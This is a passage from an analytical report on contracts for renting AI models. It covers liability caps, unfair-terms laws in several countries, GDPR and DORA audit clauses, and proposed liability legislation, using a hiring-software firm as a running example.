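With two model providers, the firm could send some applications to both models and investigate large differences in their scores, and it could switch if one model failed. But if it divided its $40,000 equally between them, the most it could recover for a fault in either model would fall to $20,000. Both models may also depend on the same hyperscaler, whose failure could stop both. Cobbe and colleagues point out that one cloud company can appear at several points in a single chain.

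#### Narrower promises

The hiring-software firm could limit its promises to employers to what it controls. Eden AI, which gives customers access to other companies' models, tells them that it doesn't control those models' performance or outputs, and that they must choose suitable providers themselves. Similarly, the hiring-software firm might promise to run a specified bias test every day and to pass on any warning within 24 hours, but not promise that the model will be fair.

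National Law Review disagrees and advises buyers to strike out disclaimers for third-party components, because the vendor chose them. That is fair when the vendor picked a model carelessly or failed to test it, and harsher when the model provider changed the model without warning, since the vendor couldn't have prevented the change. But an employer that accepts the disclaimer takes on the same risk, usually without having chosen the model or knowing how to test it.

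## Laws that strike out unfair standard terms

The hiring-software firm's contract caps liability at $40,000, lets the model provider change the terms on 30 days' notice, and gives the firm no audit rights. If the firm can't negotiate better terms, it might ask a court to strike out the worst ones. Many countries allow this even when both sides are businesses.

| Law | Businesses it protects | What happens to an unfair term |
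|---|---|---|
| US unconscionability | Any, though experienced businesses rarely succeed | The court can refuse to enforce it or narrow it |
| UK Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 | Any that buys on the supplier's written standard terms | The supplier can't rely on it |
| German Civil Code, sections 305 to 310 | Any, unless it genuinely negotiated the term | The whole term falls and ordinary law fills the gap |
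| Australian Consumer Law | Those with fewer than 100 employees or a turnover below A$10 million | The term is void, and the supplier may have to pay a penalty |
| EU Data Act, Article 13 | Any that tried and failed to change a data-related term | The term doesn't bind the buyer |

### Unconscionability in the United States

American courts can refuse to enforce a term that is unconscionable, or shockingly unfair. They usually consider both how the parties made the contract and what the term does. A take-it-or-leave-it offer counts against the supplier on the first point, as does an extremely one-sided effect on the second. In California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, strong evidence on one point can make up for weaker evidence on the other.

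The firm could easily show that it had no chance to bargain, but it would struggle to show that the cap is extreme, because the cap protects both sides and uses the same formula as other suppliers' caps. The Uniform Commercial Code, the basis of sales law in almost every state, is also much more lenient about limiting liability for commercial losses than for injuries to consumers.

Businesses sometimes succeed in getting unfair terms struck out. In *A & M Produce v. FMC* (1982), a farming company bought a tomato-sorting machine that couldn't keep up with its harvest. The seller's printed form disclaimed all warranties and excluded indirect losses, but a California appeal court refused to enforce either clause. It reasoned that only the seller could have prevented the loss, by not selling the farm an inadequate machine. The hiring-software firm could similarly argue that only the model provider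 could have tested the update before release. The provider would reply that it had warned the firm outputs might be wrong, and that the firm could have run its own tests.

Amendment clauses are most vulnerable when they allow retroactive changes. In *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009), a federal court in Texas refused to enforce an arbitration clause because Blockbuster could change its terms at any time and apply the changes to earlier events. Anthropic's clause is much safer because it provides for notice and doesn't apply changes retroactively.

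### The reasonableness test in the United Kingdom

Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a supplier that uses its own written standard terms can limit its liability for breaking the contract only if it proves that the limit was reasonable when the parties agreed to it. If the limit is a sum of money, the court considers whether the supplier could afford to pay more and whether it could have bought insurance. Courts also consider whether the customer could have got a similar contract elsewhere without the term, which was Kessler's concern about shopping around. This factor would help the hiring-software firm if every model provider used the same cap.

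The best-known software case closely resembles the firm's problem. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a city council used ICL's software to count the residents who would pay a local tax. The software counted nearly 3,000 too many, so the council set the tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. ICL's contract capped its liability at £100,000, although the company had £50 million of insurance. The Court of Appeal reduced the damages but upheld the finding that the cap was unreasonable.

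Five years later the same court upheld a cap in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson*. The customer claimed about £5.5 million over a failed computer system, and the contract capped damages at the system's price, about £105,000. The judges emphasised that both sides were experienced businesses with similar bargaining power and that the customer had negotiated the price and terms. A small firm that clicked to accept a model provider's terms is closer to the customer in *St Albans*, though it has to explain why it promised employers so much when it knew about the cap.

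The Act also controls clauses that let a supplier deliver something substantially different from what the customer reasonably expected. If the provider replaced a model with a much weaker one under the same name, the firm might use this rule to challenge the clause that allowed it. But the provider could argue that a customer who has read a warning about regular updates should expect some changes.

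### Control of standard terms in Germany

German law is stricter. A standard term is invalid if it unreasonably disadvantages the other side, contrary to good faith. The Civil Code lists banned clauses for consumer contracts, and courts also use those lists as a guide in business contracts. In 2007 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that a business can't use standard terms to exclude all liability to another business for injury or gross negligence.

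German courts generally require a limit on liability for breaching a core contractual duty to cover the losses that such a breach typically causes. A $40,000 cap would be hard to defend if the provider knew that a biased ranking could cost $1.5 million. Courts remove an invalid cap completely instead of replacing it with a lawful one, so the provider would owe the full damages that the Civil Code allows. This gives providers a good reason not to set a cap too low.

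German courts review amendment clauses in a similar way. In 2021 the Federal Court of Justice rejected a bank's clauses that treated a customer's silence as consent to almost any change in its terms. The case involved consumers, so it doesn't settle how far a model provider may change its contracts with businesses. But a clause giving the provider an unlimited right to change the contract would risk being struck out.

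A supplier can avoid the control if the parties genuinely negotiated the term. German courts require the supplier to have seriously offered to change the term, and a meeting at which it simply explained its terms isn't enough.

A supplier can more easily escape both the UK and the German rules by choosing another country's law. In the UK, this choice works unless the supplier imposed it mainly to evade the Act. In Germany, it generally works when the contract has a real connection with another country. The terms of most AI tools that Newman and Sawicki surveyed require customers to bring disputes in the provider's home jurisdiction, so these protections might not apply to a British or German customer at all.

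### Penalties in Australia

Australia's law on unfair terms protects only small businesses and consumers, but it punishes suppliers as well as striking out their terms. A term in a standard contract is unfair if it creates a significant imbalance between the parties, isn't reasonably necessary to protect the supplier's legitimate interests, and would harm the customer. The supplier has to prove that the term is necessary.

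The closest comparison to AI contracts is a case about printers and related software. In 2022 Australia's Federal Court declared 38 of Fujifilm's terms void, according to *38 contract terms in 11 Fuji small business contracts declared unfair* by the ACCC, the country's competition and consumer regulator. Fujifilm had used the terms in contracts with many thousands of small businesses, and the court banned it from using them in 11 types of standard contract for five years.

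The terms included rights to change the contract or the price, broad limits on liability, indemnities, and clauses that made outside documents part of the contract (K&L Gates, *One Size Does Not Fit All*, 2022). AI suppliers use all of these, but not always in such harsh forms. The ACCC objected that Fujifilm could create new obligations without notifying customers (*Fuji Xerox in court over alleged unfair contract terms*). That objection is weaker against Anthropic's clause than against OpenAI's May 2025 terms, which allowed minor changes without advance notice.

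#### Do penalties work?

Fujifilm's clauses were struck out, but it paid no penalty because Australia introduced penalties for unfair terms only on 9 November 2023 (HSF Kramer, 2026). Before then, a supplier could use a doubtful clause for years and risk little more than having it struck out.

PayPal's small-business contracts suggest that the change mattered. One term, which a court later found unfair, required customers to accept excessive fees as correct unless they reported the error within 60 days. The term was in PayPal's contracts until 7 November 2023, according to VCPost's *Paypal Australia Unit Used Unfair Term in Small Business Contracts, Court Finds* (2024). Penalties began two days later. The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence, though one company's case can't prove that penalties deter suppliers in general.

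Since March 2026, the maximum penalty has been A$100 million or three times the benefit the company gained, whichever is greater, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *New $100 million maximum penalty for competition and consumer law contraventions*. If the court can't work out the benefit, it uses 30% of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach in place of the tripled benefit.

Actual penalties have been far smaller. In August 2026 the Federal Court ordered CashnGo, an online lender, to pay A$3.5 million over unfair terms in its consumer loans. CashnGo admitted making 190,546 contracts with such terms after penalties began, according to *Court orders CashnGo to pay $3.5 million penalty for unfair contract terms* (2026) from ASIC, Australia's financial regulator. That is about A$18 per contract, and CashnGo has two years to pay. The court reduced the penalty because the lender cooperated.

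The ACCC has been gentler still with Mable, a platform for care services. Mable admitted it had probably used unfair terms and gave a promise that a court can enforce. Hall & Wilcox's *Assisted care services platform agrees to unfair contract terms undertaking* reports that the ACCC sought no penalty.

The Australian Treasury's *Review of the amended unfair contract terms protections* found the reforms broadly successful, though the Treasury was judging its own government's policy. The government also plans to make enforcement easier by letting regulators issue infringement notices to big businesses without a lengthy court case, according to the Treasury minister's statement *More tools to protect consumers and small businesses from unfair contract terms* (2026).

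Australian law is also harder to avoid by choosing foreign law. In *Karpik v Carnival* (2023), the High Court applied the unfair-terms rules to a Canadian passenger's cruise contract because the cruise company did business in Australia, even though the contract was made outside Australia under American terms. The court struck out a clause that stopped passengers from joining a class action. A small Australian software firm could rely on the same reasoning against an American model provider.

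### Data-related terms under the EU Data Act

Article 13 of the European Union's Data Act covers contracts between businesses of any size, but only their terms on data access and use, and on liability and remedies for breaching data-related obligations. Such a term is unfair if it "grossly deviates from good commercial practice", contrary to good faith and fair dealing.

The Act lists some terms that are always unfair, including those that exclude liability for gross negligence. A second list covers terms that courts presume to be unfair unless the supplier proves otherwise, such as a cap that "inappropriately" limits liability. The rules can apply even when data isn't the main subject of the contract, according to Maples Group's *The EU Data Act's Unfair Terms Rules*.

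The hiring-software firm could therefore challenge the $40,000 cap if the model provider leaked job applications after promising to keep them secure. The firm probably couldn't challenge the cap if an update made the model biased, because the provider wouldn't have broken any data-related obligation.

It isn't clear what happens when one cap covers both kinds of failure. The Act's preamble exempts parts of a contract that have nothing to do with data. But *Unfair contractual terms*, by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that an unfair term is generally struck out as a whole. A firm whose data leaked might then escape the cap for other claims too. A provider could prevent this by writing two separate caps.

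The rule on amendments is just as narrow, covering the price and substantive conditions such as the quality or quantity of the data to be shared. In an open-ended contract, the supplier may keep the right to change terms if the contract gives a valid reason and the customer gets reasonable notice and can end the contract at no cost. A clause that lets a provider raise prices at any time without giving a reason might break this rule. A decision to replace the model would normally fall outside it.

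#### Buyers have to ask

Article 13 protects a buyer only if it tried to change the term and failed, so a firm that simply clicked to accept would get no protection. The Bundesnetzagentur treats any request to change the term as an attempt to negotiate, so an email asking for a higher cap might be enough. The supplier must then prove that it didn't impose the term. Small firms without lawyers need the protection most, but they are the least likely to know that they should send the email. If many firms did send it, their emails would be better evidence that buyers want these terms than a template clause is.

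The rules apply to contracts made after 12 September 2025. From 12 September 2027 they will also cover older contracts that have no end date or run until at least 11 January 2034. Courts have therefore had little time to decide what good commercial practice requires of an AI supplier.

### What striking out a clause can't do

None of these laws would give the hiring-software firm a right to an audit. A court can consider whether the cap in the contract is unfair, but the contract has no audit clause, and striking out other terms would not add one. Nor would it add a requirement for incident notices about faults in the model's behaviour.

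Striking out a clause can, however, restore a duty that the clause had displaced, because contract law has default rules for matters the parties don't settle. In 2006 Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated a contract for software used over the internet as mainly a rental. German law requires anyone who rents something out to keep it fit for its agreed use. If a court treated model access the same way and struck out an "as is" clause, the provider would have to correct serious faults. German contract law also requires parties to consider each other's interests, which might include a duty to warn of a known danger. But no default rule gives a customer the right to send in an auditor every year.

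Removing a cap can also make safety testing worth the money. In the earlier example of an update that harmed a hundred customers, the $5 million test cost more than the provider's capped liability, but far less than the provider would owe without the caps. The provider would owe the larger amount only if the customers could prove that it broke the contract, so a court would often have to strike out the "as is" clause too.

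Courts occasionally add wording. In the CashnGo case, the court replaced some unfair terms with new ones that let borrowers opt out of unscheduled withdrawals from their bank accounts. But the lender had agreed to the order, and the new terms dealt with a practice its contract already covered. A legislator who wants audits has to require them, as some financial laws do.

Contract templates could fill part of the gap in Europe, though suppliers could decline to use them. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* describes standard clauses for cloud contracts, meant to help companies comply with the Data Act. The proposal isn't law yet. In October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced only that member states had agreed on a negotiating position.

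### Claims that a contract can't exclude

Some laws give injured people a claim that no contract can remove. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does this for defective products, including software and AI systems. It applies to products that companies bring to market from 9 December 2026.

Suppose a company rents a model for an app that advises patients on their medicines, and after a faulty update the app recommends twice the safe dose to a patient. The patient can claim against the app company, and also against the model provider if the model was a defective component. Neither company can rely on a liability cap against the patient, even one the patient clicked to accept. The provider also can't avoid liability by arguing that the model was safe when it was released, because the directive covers faults caused by updates under the manufacturer's control.

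The patient may also get some of the information an audit would have provided. If the patient presents a plausible case, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. Such an order comes only after someone has been hurt, but the prospect gives providers a reason to keep good test records and act on bad results.

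The directive doesn't protect the app company in the same way. It stops a company from limiting its liability to the injured person, but contracts and national law still largely decide how companies split the cost. If a court ordered the app company to pay €2 million, the cap in its contract might stop it from recovering most of that from the provider. If the patient sued the provider, it might use an indemnity to recover the money from the app company. But an indemnity from a small company isn't worth much, so a large provider could well end up bearing the loss itself.

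Only individuals can claim under the directive, so an employer would get nothing for a biased ranking. A rejected applicant would also get nothing, because the directive doesn't cover that kind of loss.

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, proposed in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would cover many more kinds of harm. It would make AI developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about a product, and unreasonably dangerous defects. Harm would include financial and reputational injury, so a rejected applicant could sue the model provider if they could prove the fault and the loss.

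The bill also applies to contracts between a developer and a "deployer", a business that uses the AI or offers it to others. A developer couldn't include a term that waives rights, rules out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably limits liability" for harm that the bill covers. Any such term would be unenforceable, and the US Attorney General could seek penalties from a developer that used one. This would threaten the $40,000 cap and probably the arbitration clause. The bill doesn't explain which limits are unreasonable, so a court might still accept a cap that a large customer had negotiated.

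The same restriction would apply to deployers' standard terms. The hiring-software firm could lose the $60,000 cap in its contract with the employer, and the provider could lose its cap too. In return, the firm could usually leave a lawsuit early. A court would have to dismiss a deployer from the case if the developer was also a defendant and could pay, unless the deployer had substantially modified the AI or deliberately misused it. The loss would then fall on the company that controls the model, the reverse of what happens under today's contracts.

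The draft has some gaps:

- A deployer could have to pay in the developer's place if the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. It could then claim the money back from the developer, but those are exactly the cases in which it would be hard to collect.
- The bill lets individuals and government lawyers sue over banned contract terms, but doesn't mention companies. The software firm could still argue in an ordinary contract dispute that the cap was unenforceable.
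- A claim over a missing warning depends on what the developer knew, or should have foreseen, when the product "left the developer's control". A rented model stays on servers that the supplier controls, so it is unclear whether the developer would have to warn customers about a fault that it discovered later.

The bill is unlikely to become law in its present form. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025, and it has been in committee since, according to BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act*. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

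Two other proposals in Congress concern harm to outsiders, whom the buyer and supplier have little reason to protect in their contract. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft proposal that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

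### Proposals to void terms and penalise their use

Newman and Sawicki want American lawmakers to void certain one-sided AI terms and to consider penalising companies that keep using them. They are particularly concerned about indemnities, which could expose an ordinary user to a ruinous copyright claim. They think some state courts might already find these clauses unconscionable and refuse to enforce them, but they prefer a federal law to leaving each user to challenge a large company alone.

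They don't expect clearer disclosure to solve the problem. In one experiment they cite, people who saw an unenforceable term became more likely to believe it was enforceable. A rule that makes harsh terms valid whenever the customer gives proper consent could even encourage more companies to use them.

Making a term void may not be enough either, because people can still obey it. Since 1872, California has refused to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, yet employers there kept putting them in contracts and some workers complied. The hiring-software firm might accept $40,000 without asking a lawyer whether the cap was valid. A penalty would give the provider a reason to remove the cap even if the customer didn't know the law.

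Newman and Sawicki would reserve the strongest response for companies that combine several one-sided terms. A ban on class-action waivers, for example, would achieve little if a provider could still cap damages at $50 and require every customer to sue in the provider's home city. They note that a Senate bill on the misuse of personal data would void only arbitration clauses and class-action waivers, leaving damages caps in place.

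#### Price

A supplier that can't limit its liability will charge more. In the earlier example, the hiring-software firm's price would rise by more than a third. The provider might refuse to serve recruiters, or raise the price for everyone, so that a recipe site would help pay for the risks of hiring software.

But under the cap, the software firm, the employer or the applicants already bear those risks. Shifting the cost to the provider is worthwhile if the provider can reduce the risk cheaply, as it can by testing an update before release. It makes less sense when the software firm's own instructions caused the bias. A law that voided caps only for gross negligence, or for faults the provider knew about and hid, would raise prices much less than one that voided every cap.

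#### Certainty

Suppliers and insurers need to know in advance which clauses courts will enforce. A general test of reasonableness makes this hard to predict. In the British cases, the same court rejected a £100,000 cap and upheld one of about £105,000. Penalties raise the cost of a wrong guess, because the supplier pays the penalty as well as losing the clause.

Lists of banned terms, like those in the Data Act, reduce this problem. Newman and Sawicki's idea of penalising combinations of terms would make it worse unless lawmakers specified the combinations. Regulators could also warn a supplier first and seek penalties only if it kept the term.

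#### Freedom of contract

The Data Act's preamble describes most one-sided business terms as a normal expression of freedom of contract. A bank may sensibly accept a low liability cap in return for a lower price, and if a court later removed the cap, the bank would get protection it had chosen not to buy. For this reason, Germany's governing parties agreed in 2025 to loosen controls on standard terms in contracts between large companies. The Business Council of Australia's *Submission to the Review of the Amended Unfair Contract Terms (UCT) Protections*, written for the country's biggest companies, supports safeguards for consumers and "genuinely vulnerable small businesses".

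This is a good reason to leave negotiated contracts between large companies alone, but a much weaker reason to enforce a cap against a small firm that had no chance to change it. A rejected applicant never agreed to any of these contracts, so freedom of contract can't justify making the applicant bear the loss.

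## Contract clauses required by financial and data protection law

Courts can strike out an unfair clause but rarely add a missing one. Legislators can get a clause into a contract by forbidding buyers to sign without it. In the earlier example, no model provider would offer an audit right, because it cost the provider 8 per customer and was worth only 5 to the buyer. Now suppose the law forbids banks to rent a model without an audit right, and the provider earns 30 from each bank. The provider would lose that 30 by refusing, so it accepts the audit right and keeps 22 after the cost of 8.

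Legally required clauses also keep a careful buyer from being at a disadvantage to its competitors. A bank that insisted on audits by itself might pay more for its software than other banks do, but the law makes all banks ask for them. The supplier can then write one addendum to its main contract for the whole sector, and a small bank with no bargaining power can get the same addendum as a large one.

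A supplier may prefer to lose a customer who brings in less money than a required clause costs. Under Cogny's *DORA Addendum* (2026), financial firms that buy the company's AI marketing tool on its Cloud plan get the clauses that EU law requires, but Cogny doesn't offer its Solo plan for regulated functions.

### Audits and breach notices under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data for the controller. When an employer ranks applicants with the hiring software, the employer is normally the controller and the software firm is its processor. The model provider is a sub-processor, which handles the same data for the software firm.

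Article 28 of the GDPR requires a controller to have a contract with any processor it uses. The contract must require the processor to follow the controller's instructions, keep the data secure, help after a breach, and delete or return the data when the service ends. The processor must also provide the information needed to show that it complies, and allow audits, including inspections. If it uses a sub-processor, it must impose the same data protection duties on that company and is liable if that company fails to meet them.

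The software firm therefore doesn't need bargaining power to get the right to audit the model provider's handling of applicants' data. Regulators can fine either side up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking Article 28, so the provider has its own legal reason to offer the clause. The two largest independent providers both include it, in OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) and Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025).

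| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How often the customer can audit | Once a year | Once in 12 months, or more if there are signs of non-compliance or a regulator requires it |
| Whether reports can replace an audit | Yes, a summary of audit reports, where the law permits | No, though Anthropic also supplies reports |
| Who pays for the audit | The customer | The customer, but Anthropic bears its own costs if the law requires the audit or it follows a breach |
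| Notice of a personal data breach | Without undue delay | Without undue delay, and within 48 hours |
| Time to object to a new sub-processor | 30 days | 15 days |

OpenAI grants the audit right only as far as data protection law requires and, where the law permits, can offer a summary of existing reports instead. It is unclear how often the law permits this, since Article 28 specifically mentions inspections. ConductAtlas' *Audit Rights* notes that large AI providers commonly rely on outside certificates rather than customer inspections. For another product, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Sites Data Processing Addendum* allows audits only if the customer has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the agreement.

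Anthropic can't substitute a report for an audit, but details such as the start date, scope and duration need its agreement, so it could delay an audit by disputing them. The customer may use the results only to meet its regulatory audit requirements or to confirm that Anthropic complies with the addendum, so the software firm couldn't advertise a good result.

#### A leak and a biased update

The GDPR gives a controller 72 hours to report most personal data breaches to its regulator. Data protection authorities generally treat the controller as aware of a breach at its processor once the processor has reported it. Every company in the chain has a duty to report the breach to the next, but the delays still add up. If Anthropic took 48 hours to warn the software firm and the firm took another day to warn the employer, the regulator might not hear until six days after Anthropic discovered the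 breach.

That duty wouldn't apply if an update made the model score women lower. OpenAI and Anthropic both define a breach as a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or unauthorised access to it. Their audit clauses also cover only data handling.

The addenda have one clause that might help with model behaviour. Both providers promise reasonable help with data protection impact assessments. The GDPR requires these assessments before a company uses personal data in ways likely to create a high risk for people. Automated ranking of job applicants would usually need one, and the assessment has to cover risks to people's rights, including discrimination. The software firm could use this clause to ask the model provider what it already knows about bias.

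The answer might still disappoint the firm, because neither provider has promised to run a new bias test. OpenAI's duty depends on the information available to it, and Anthropic's covers the assessment of Anthropic's own processing of the customer's data.

The liability cap can also remain in place. Both providers accept responsibility for their sub-processors, but only within the liability limits in the main contract. The cap wouldn't bind an applicant harmed by a leak, who could claim compensation directly from a processor that had broken its own duties under the GDPR. But the software firm might still be unable to recover its own losses above $40,000.

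### What DORA requires of financial firms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, aims to keep banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial businesses working when their technology fails or is attacked. Its contract rules cover information and communications technology (ICT) services, a category broad enough to include rented AI models.

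Under Article 28, a financial firm stays fully responsible for its compliance when it relies on an outside supplier. It must keep a register of its ICT contracts and check a supplier before signing. It also needs a plan for leaving any supplier that supports a "critical or important" function, meaning a function whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, its services or its ability to comply with the law.

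Suppose a bank subscribes to the hiring software. Hiring probably isn't a critical function, since the bank could interview people without the software for a few weeks. If the bank used the same model to check payments for fraud, that function would probably be critical.

Article 30 requires both contracts to describe the service, specify where the supplier processes data, set service levels, and let the bank recover its data if the supplier goes bankrupt. The supplier must cooperate with the bank's regulators and help with incidents, for free or at a price set in advance. The bank must be able to end the contract in certain cases, for example if the supplier's security proves weak.

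The fraud-checking contract needs much stronger clauses:

- The bank, its appointed auditor and its regulator get unrestricted rights to access, inspect and audit the supplier.
- The supplier must report anything that could materially affect its ability to provide the service as agreed.
- The supplier must take part in threat-led penetration tests, in which friendly hackers imitate real attackers, if the bank has to run them.
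- The supplier must keep providing the service for a transition period while the bank moves elsewhere.
- The contract must set precise performance targets.

DORA doesn't specify what performance targets should measure, so they could include safety. The bank could negotiate a maximum share of frauds that the model may miss, or a maximum gap between the rates at which it wrongly blocks payments from different groups of customers. But the supplier could offer targets for uptime and response speed instead, and the contract might still comply, because DORA doesn't require a safety obligation.

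#### Subcontractors

The bank may buy its fraud checks from a software company that rents the model from a model provider. Article 30 requires the contract to specify whether the supplier may subcontract a critical function and on what conditions. More detailed EU rules adopted in 2025 require the supplier to get the bank the same audit rights over subcontractors that support the critical function as the bank has over the supplier. The model provider could therefore have to give the bank's auditor access, even though the bank didn't buy the model directly.

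This avoids the privity problem, but it makes the software company more dependent on the model provider's cooperation. If the provider refuses, the bank can't lawfully use the software company for this function.

### What suppliers offer

Two addenda from AI companies show how suppliers turn these rules into contract terms. The *DORA Addendum* from CodeRabbit, which sells an AI tool that reviews code, lists the parts of Article 30 beside the clauses meant to satisfy them. DeepL, which develops translation models, summarises its terms in its own *DORA Addendum*. The table compares some of the two companies' promises with the law. Requirements marked "critical" apply only to critical or important functions.

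| Subject | DORA | CodeRabbit | DeepL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Unrestricted right (critical) | To be negotiated once CodeRabbit agrees that the function is critical | One a year, with extra audits by agreement and at the customer's cost |
| Incident help | Free or at a price set in advance | Assistance free if CodeRabbit alone caused the incident | Reasonable support |
| Subcontractors | Same audit rights for the bank (critical) | CodeRabbit remains responsible for the service | Two weeks' notice of changes, but no direct audits |
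| Exit | Adequate transition period (critical) | A period to be agreed, at current prices | Contract includes termination rights |

Both companies assume by default that customers don't use their products for critical functions. DeepL tells each financial firm to make its own assessment. CodeRabbit accepts the stronger duties only if it also agrees in writing that the function is critical. If a bank decides that a function is critical and CodeRabbit disagrees, the bank gets no audit right but still has to obey DORA, so it must stop using the tool for that function.

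CodeRabbit has a reasonable argument, since a bank's customers could still make payments if the code-review tool went offline. But a tool that kept running and approved faulty changes to the payment system without anyone noticing could do far more damage than a day-long outage. A bank that judges a service only by what would happen in an outage could underestimate the risk.

The detailed terms also weaken CodeRabbit's other promises. It charges its current professional rates for some incident help, and describes this as a price set in advance. It doesn't have to cooperate with regulators if that would reveal confidential or proprietary information. For most breaches of the addendum, the customer can end the contract only after giving CodeRabbit 30 business days to fix the problem. The addendum creates no new right to damages, and the main contract's liability limits still apply.

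Suppliers can also reserve stronger clauses for certain customers. Sentry, which sells error-monitoring software, offers a basic DORA addendum that customers can sign online, but it offers additional provisions for critical uses only to customers on its Enterprise plan. A small bank may therefore have to buy a larger package to get an audit right that the law requires.

Microsoft's *DORA contract mapping* describes an addendum for eligible financial firms that covers data security, monitoring and reporting. Customers get an additional right to terminate if they disagree with a material change involving one of Microsoft's important subcontractors. This is useful protection, but a bank could take much longer to leave Microsoft than to replace a code-review tool.

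#### Disputes with vendors

DORA led to difficult contract negotiations. *Dora flood pitches banks against vendors*, published by Risk.net before the January 2025 deadline, reports that lawyers warned of a "battle of the forms", in which banks and suppliers each push their own contract text. James Mulligan of Morgan Lewis called the renegotiation "very challenging". Some firms asked for late changes unrelated to resilience, so suppliers who objected weren't always resisting a legal requirement.

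Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* gives the suppliers' side. The law firm has represented suppliers in these negotiations and advises them to understand the limits of banks' duties as well as the duties themselves. This is sensible when a bank demands an unlimited audit of a minor service, but it could also help a supplier avoid a clause the bank needs. Neither account gives the number of deals that failed.

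#### What the addenda say about market power

Providers added these clauses largely because the law required them, and market concentration didn't prevent it. CodeRabbit numbers its promises to match Article 30 of DORA and makes them only to financial firms the regulation covers. Microsoft says it designed its addendum to address the remaining parts of the regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic offer no general audit right in their main business terms, but both offer one for personal data.

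The size of a supplier also doesn't explain how narrow its clauses are. CodeRabbit has a much smaller market share than Anthropic, but its DORA addendum makes audits harder to get than Anthropic's data addendum does. The comparison is rough because the two documents cover different laws, but it suggests that suppliers of any size will narrow a required clause when the law allows it.

A supplier with market power could still influence the price and detailed terms. For example, a bank with only one suitable supplier may have to pay for every audit and accept the supplier's timetable. DORA also puts the duty to include the clauses mainly on the bank, so a bank that signs without them breaks the law. A supplier that refuses them loses the sale but doesn't necessarily break the law.

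### Pooled audits

In a pooled audit, several customers appoint one auditor and share the results. DORA's detailed rules allow this for critical functions. Suppose twenty banks use the same model provider and an audit costs each of them €100,000. Separate audits would cost €2 million in total, and the provider would host twenty visits. If one larger, shared audit cost €300,000, each bank would pay €15,000 and the provider would host one visit.

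European financial firms have already jointly examined cloud companies through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group. Huertas and Schmidt, in *ESAs publish first list of critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*, advise banks to check whether a supplier's addendum allows on-site inspections or offers only pooled audits and independent reports. They also suggest checking how often a bank can audit and who pays.

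The rules let banks use the supplier's certificates and reports, but a bank can't rely on these alone indefinitely for a critical function. This is stricter than the practice of answering GDPR audit requests with a summary. A bank needs to know whether the reports cover the service it uses and whether the auditor tested what matters to it.

Pooling would also suit an audit of model behaviour, if the contract let the auditor examine more than security. For example, one auditor could test whether a model follows instructions hidden in documents, and share the result with every bank. Each bank would still have to test how well the model detects fraud.

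### Direct supervision of critical suppliers

DORA makes regulators as well as customers responsible for supervising the largest suppliers. The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, can designate a supplier as critical to the financial system. A designated supplier must answer their questions and admit their inspectors, whatever its contracts with banks say.

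The European Supervisory Authorities named the first 19 critical ICT suppliers on 18 November 2025. They began with the contract registers that financial firms must keep (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). With national regulators, they then assessed how much the financial system depended on each supplier, whether it supported critical functions, and how easily firms could replace it. Suppliers could object before the final decision.

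The list includes AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and other technology and data companies such as Oracle, SAP and Bloomberg. None of the 19 is an independent model provider like OpenAI or Anthropic. Google develops the Gemini models, so supervision of Google Cloud could reach some uses of Gemini. When a bank uses Claude through AWS, regulators directly supervise AWS but not Anthropic.

#### What the supervisors can do

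Supervisors can request documents, inspect a supplier and recommend changes. If the supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, supervisors can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover until it complies, for up to six months. For a company with a yearly turnover of $100 billion, the maximum penalty would be about $2.7 million a day, or about $500 million over six months.

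Unlike an order, a recommendation can be rejected if the supplier explains why. As a last resort, national regulators can then require financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. That would put enormous commercial pressure on the supplier, but it could also hurt those firms, which might have no replacement ready.

The cloud providers' corporate structure may also limit supervisors. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators' control over the providers could be limited, although the list includes some EU subsidiaries. An inspector in Ireland or Luxembourg may need information or decisions from a parent company in the United States.

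#### Could model providers be next?

The authorities have to update the list every year, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025). In early December 2026, Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) still referred to the original 19 suppliers and confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic weren't among them.

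At a conference in Paris on 2 December, officials said that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the authorities' joint oversight work, said AI companies had shown interest in joining the regime, but he gave no timetable. A supplier can ask for designation under DORA. A model provider might do so to reassure banks, though it would have to accept inspections and pay supervision fees.

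Designation would solve part of the bargaining problem, because supervisors could examine a provider on behalf of the whole financial sector. But the regime concerns ICT risk and the resilience of services to financial firms, so supervisors might not prioritize a model risk such as biased ranking of job applicants. Banks would also still have to obtain the required clauses and manage their suppliers.

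#### The United Kingdom

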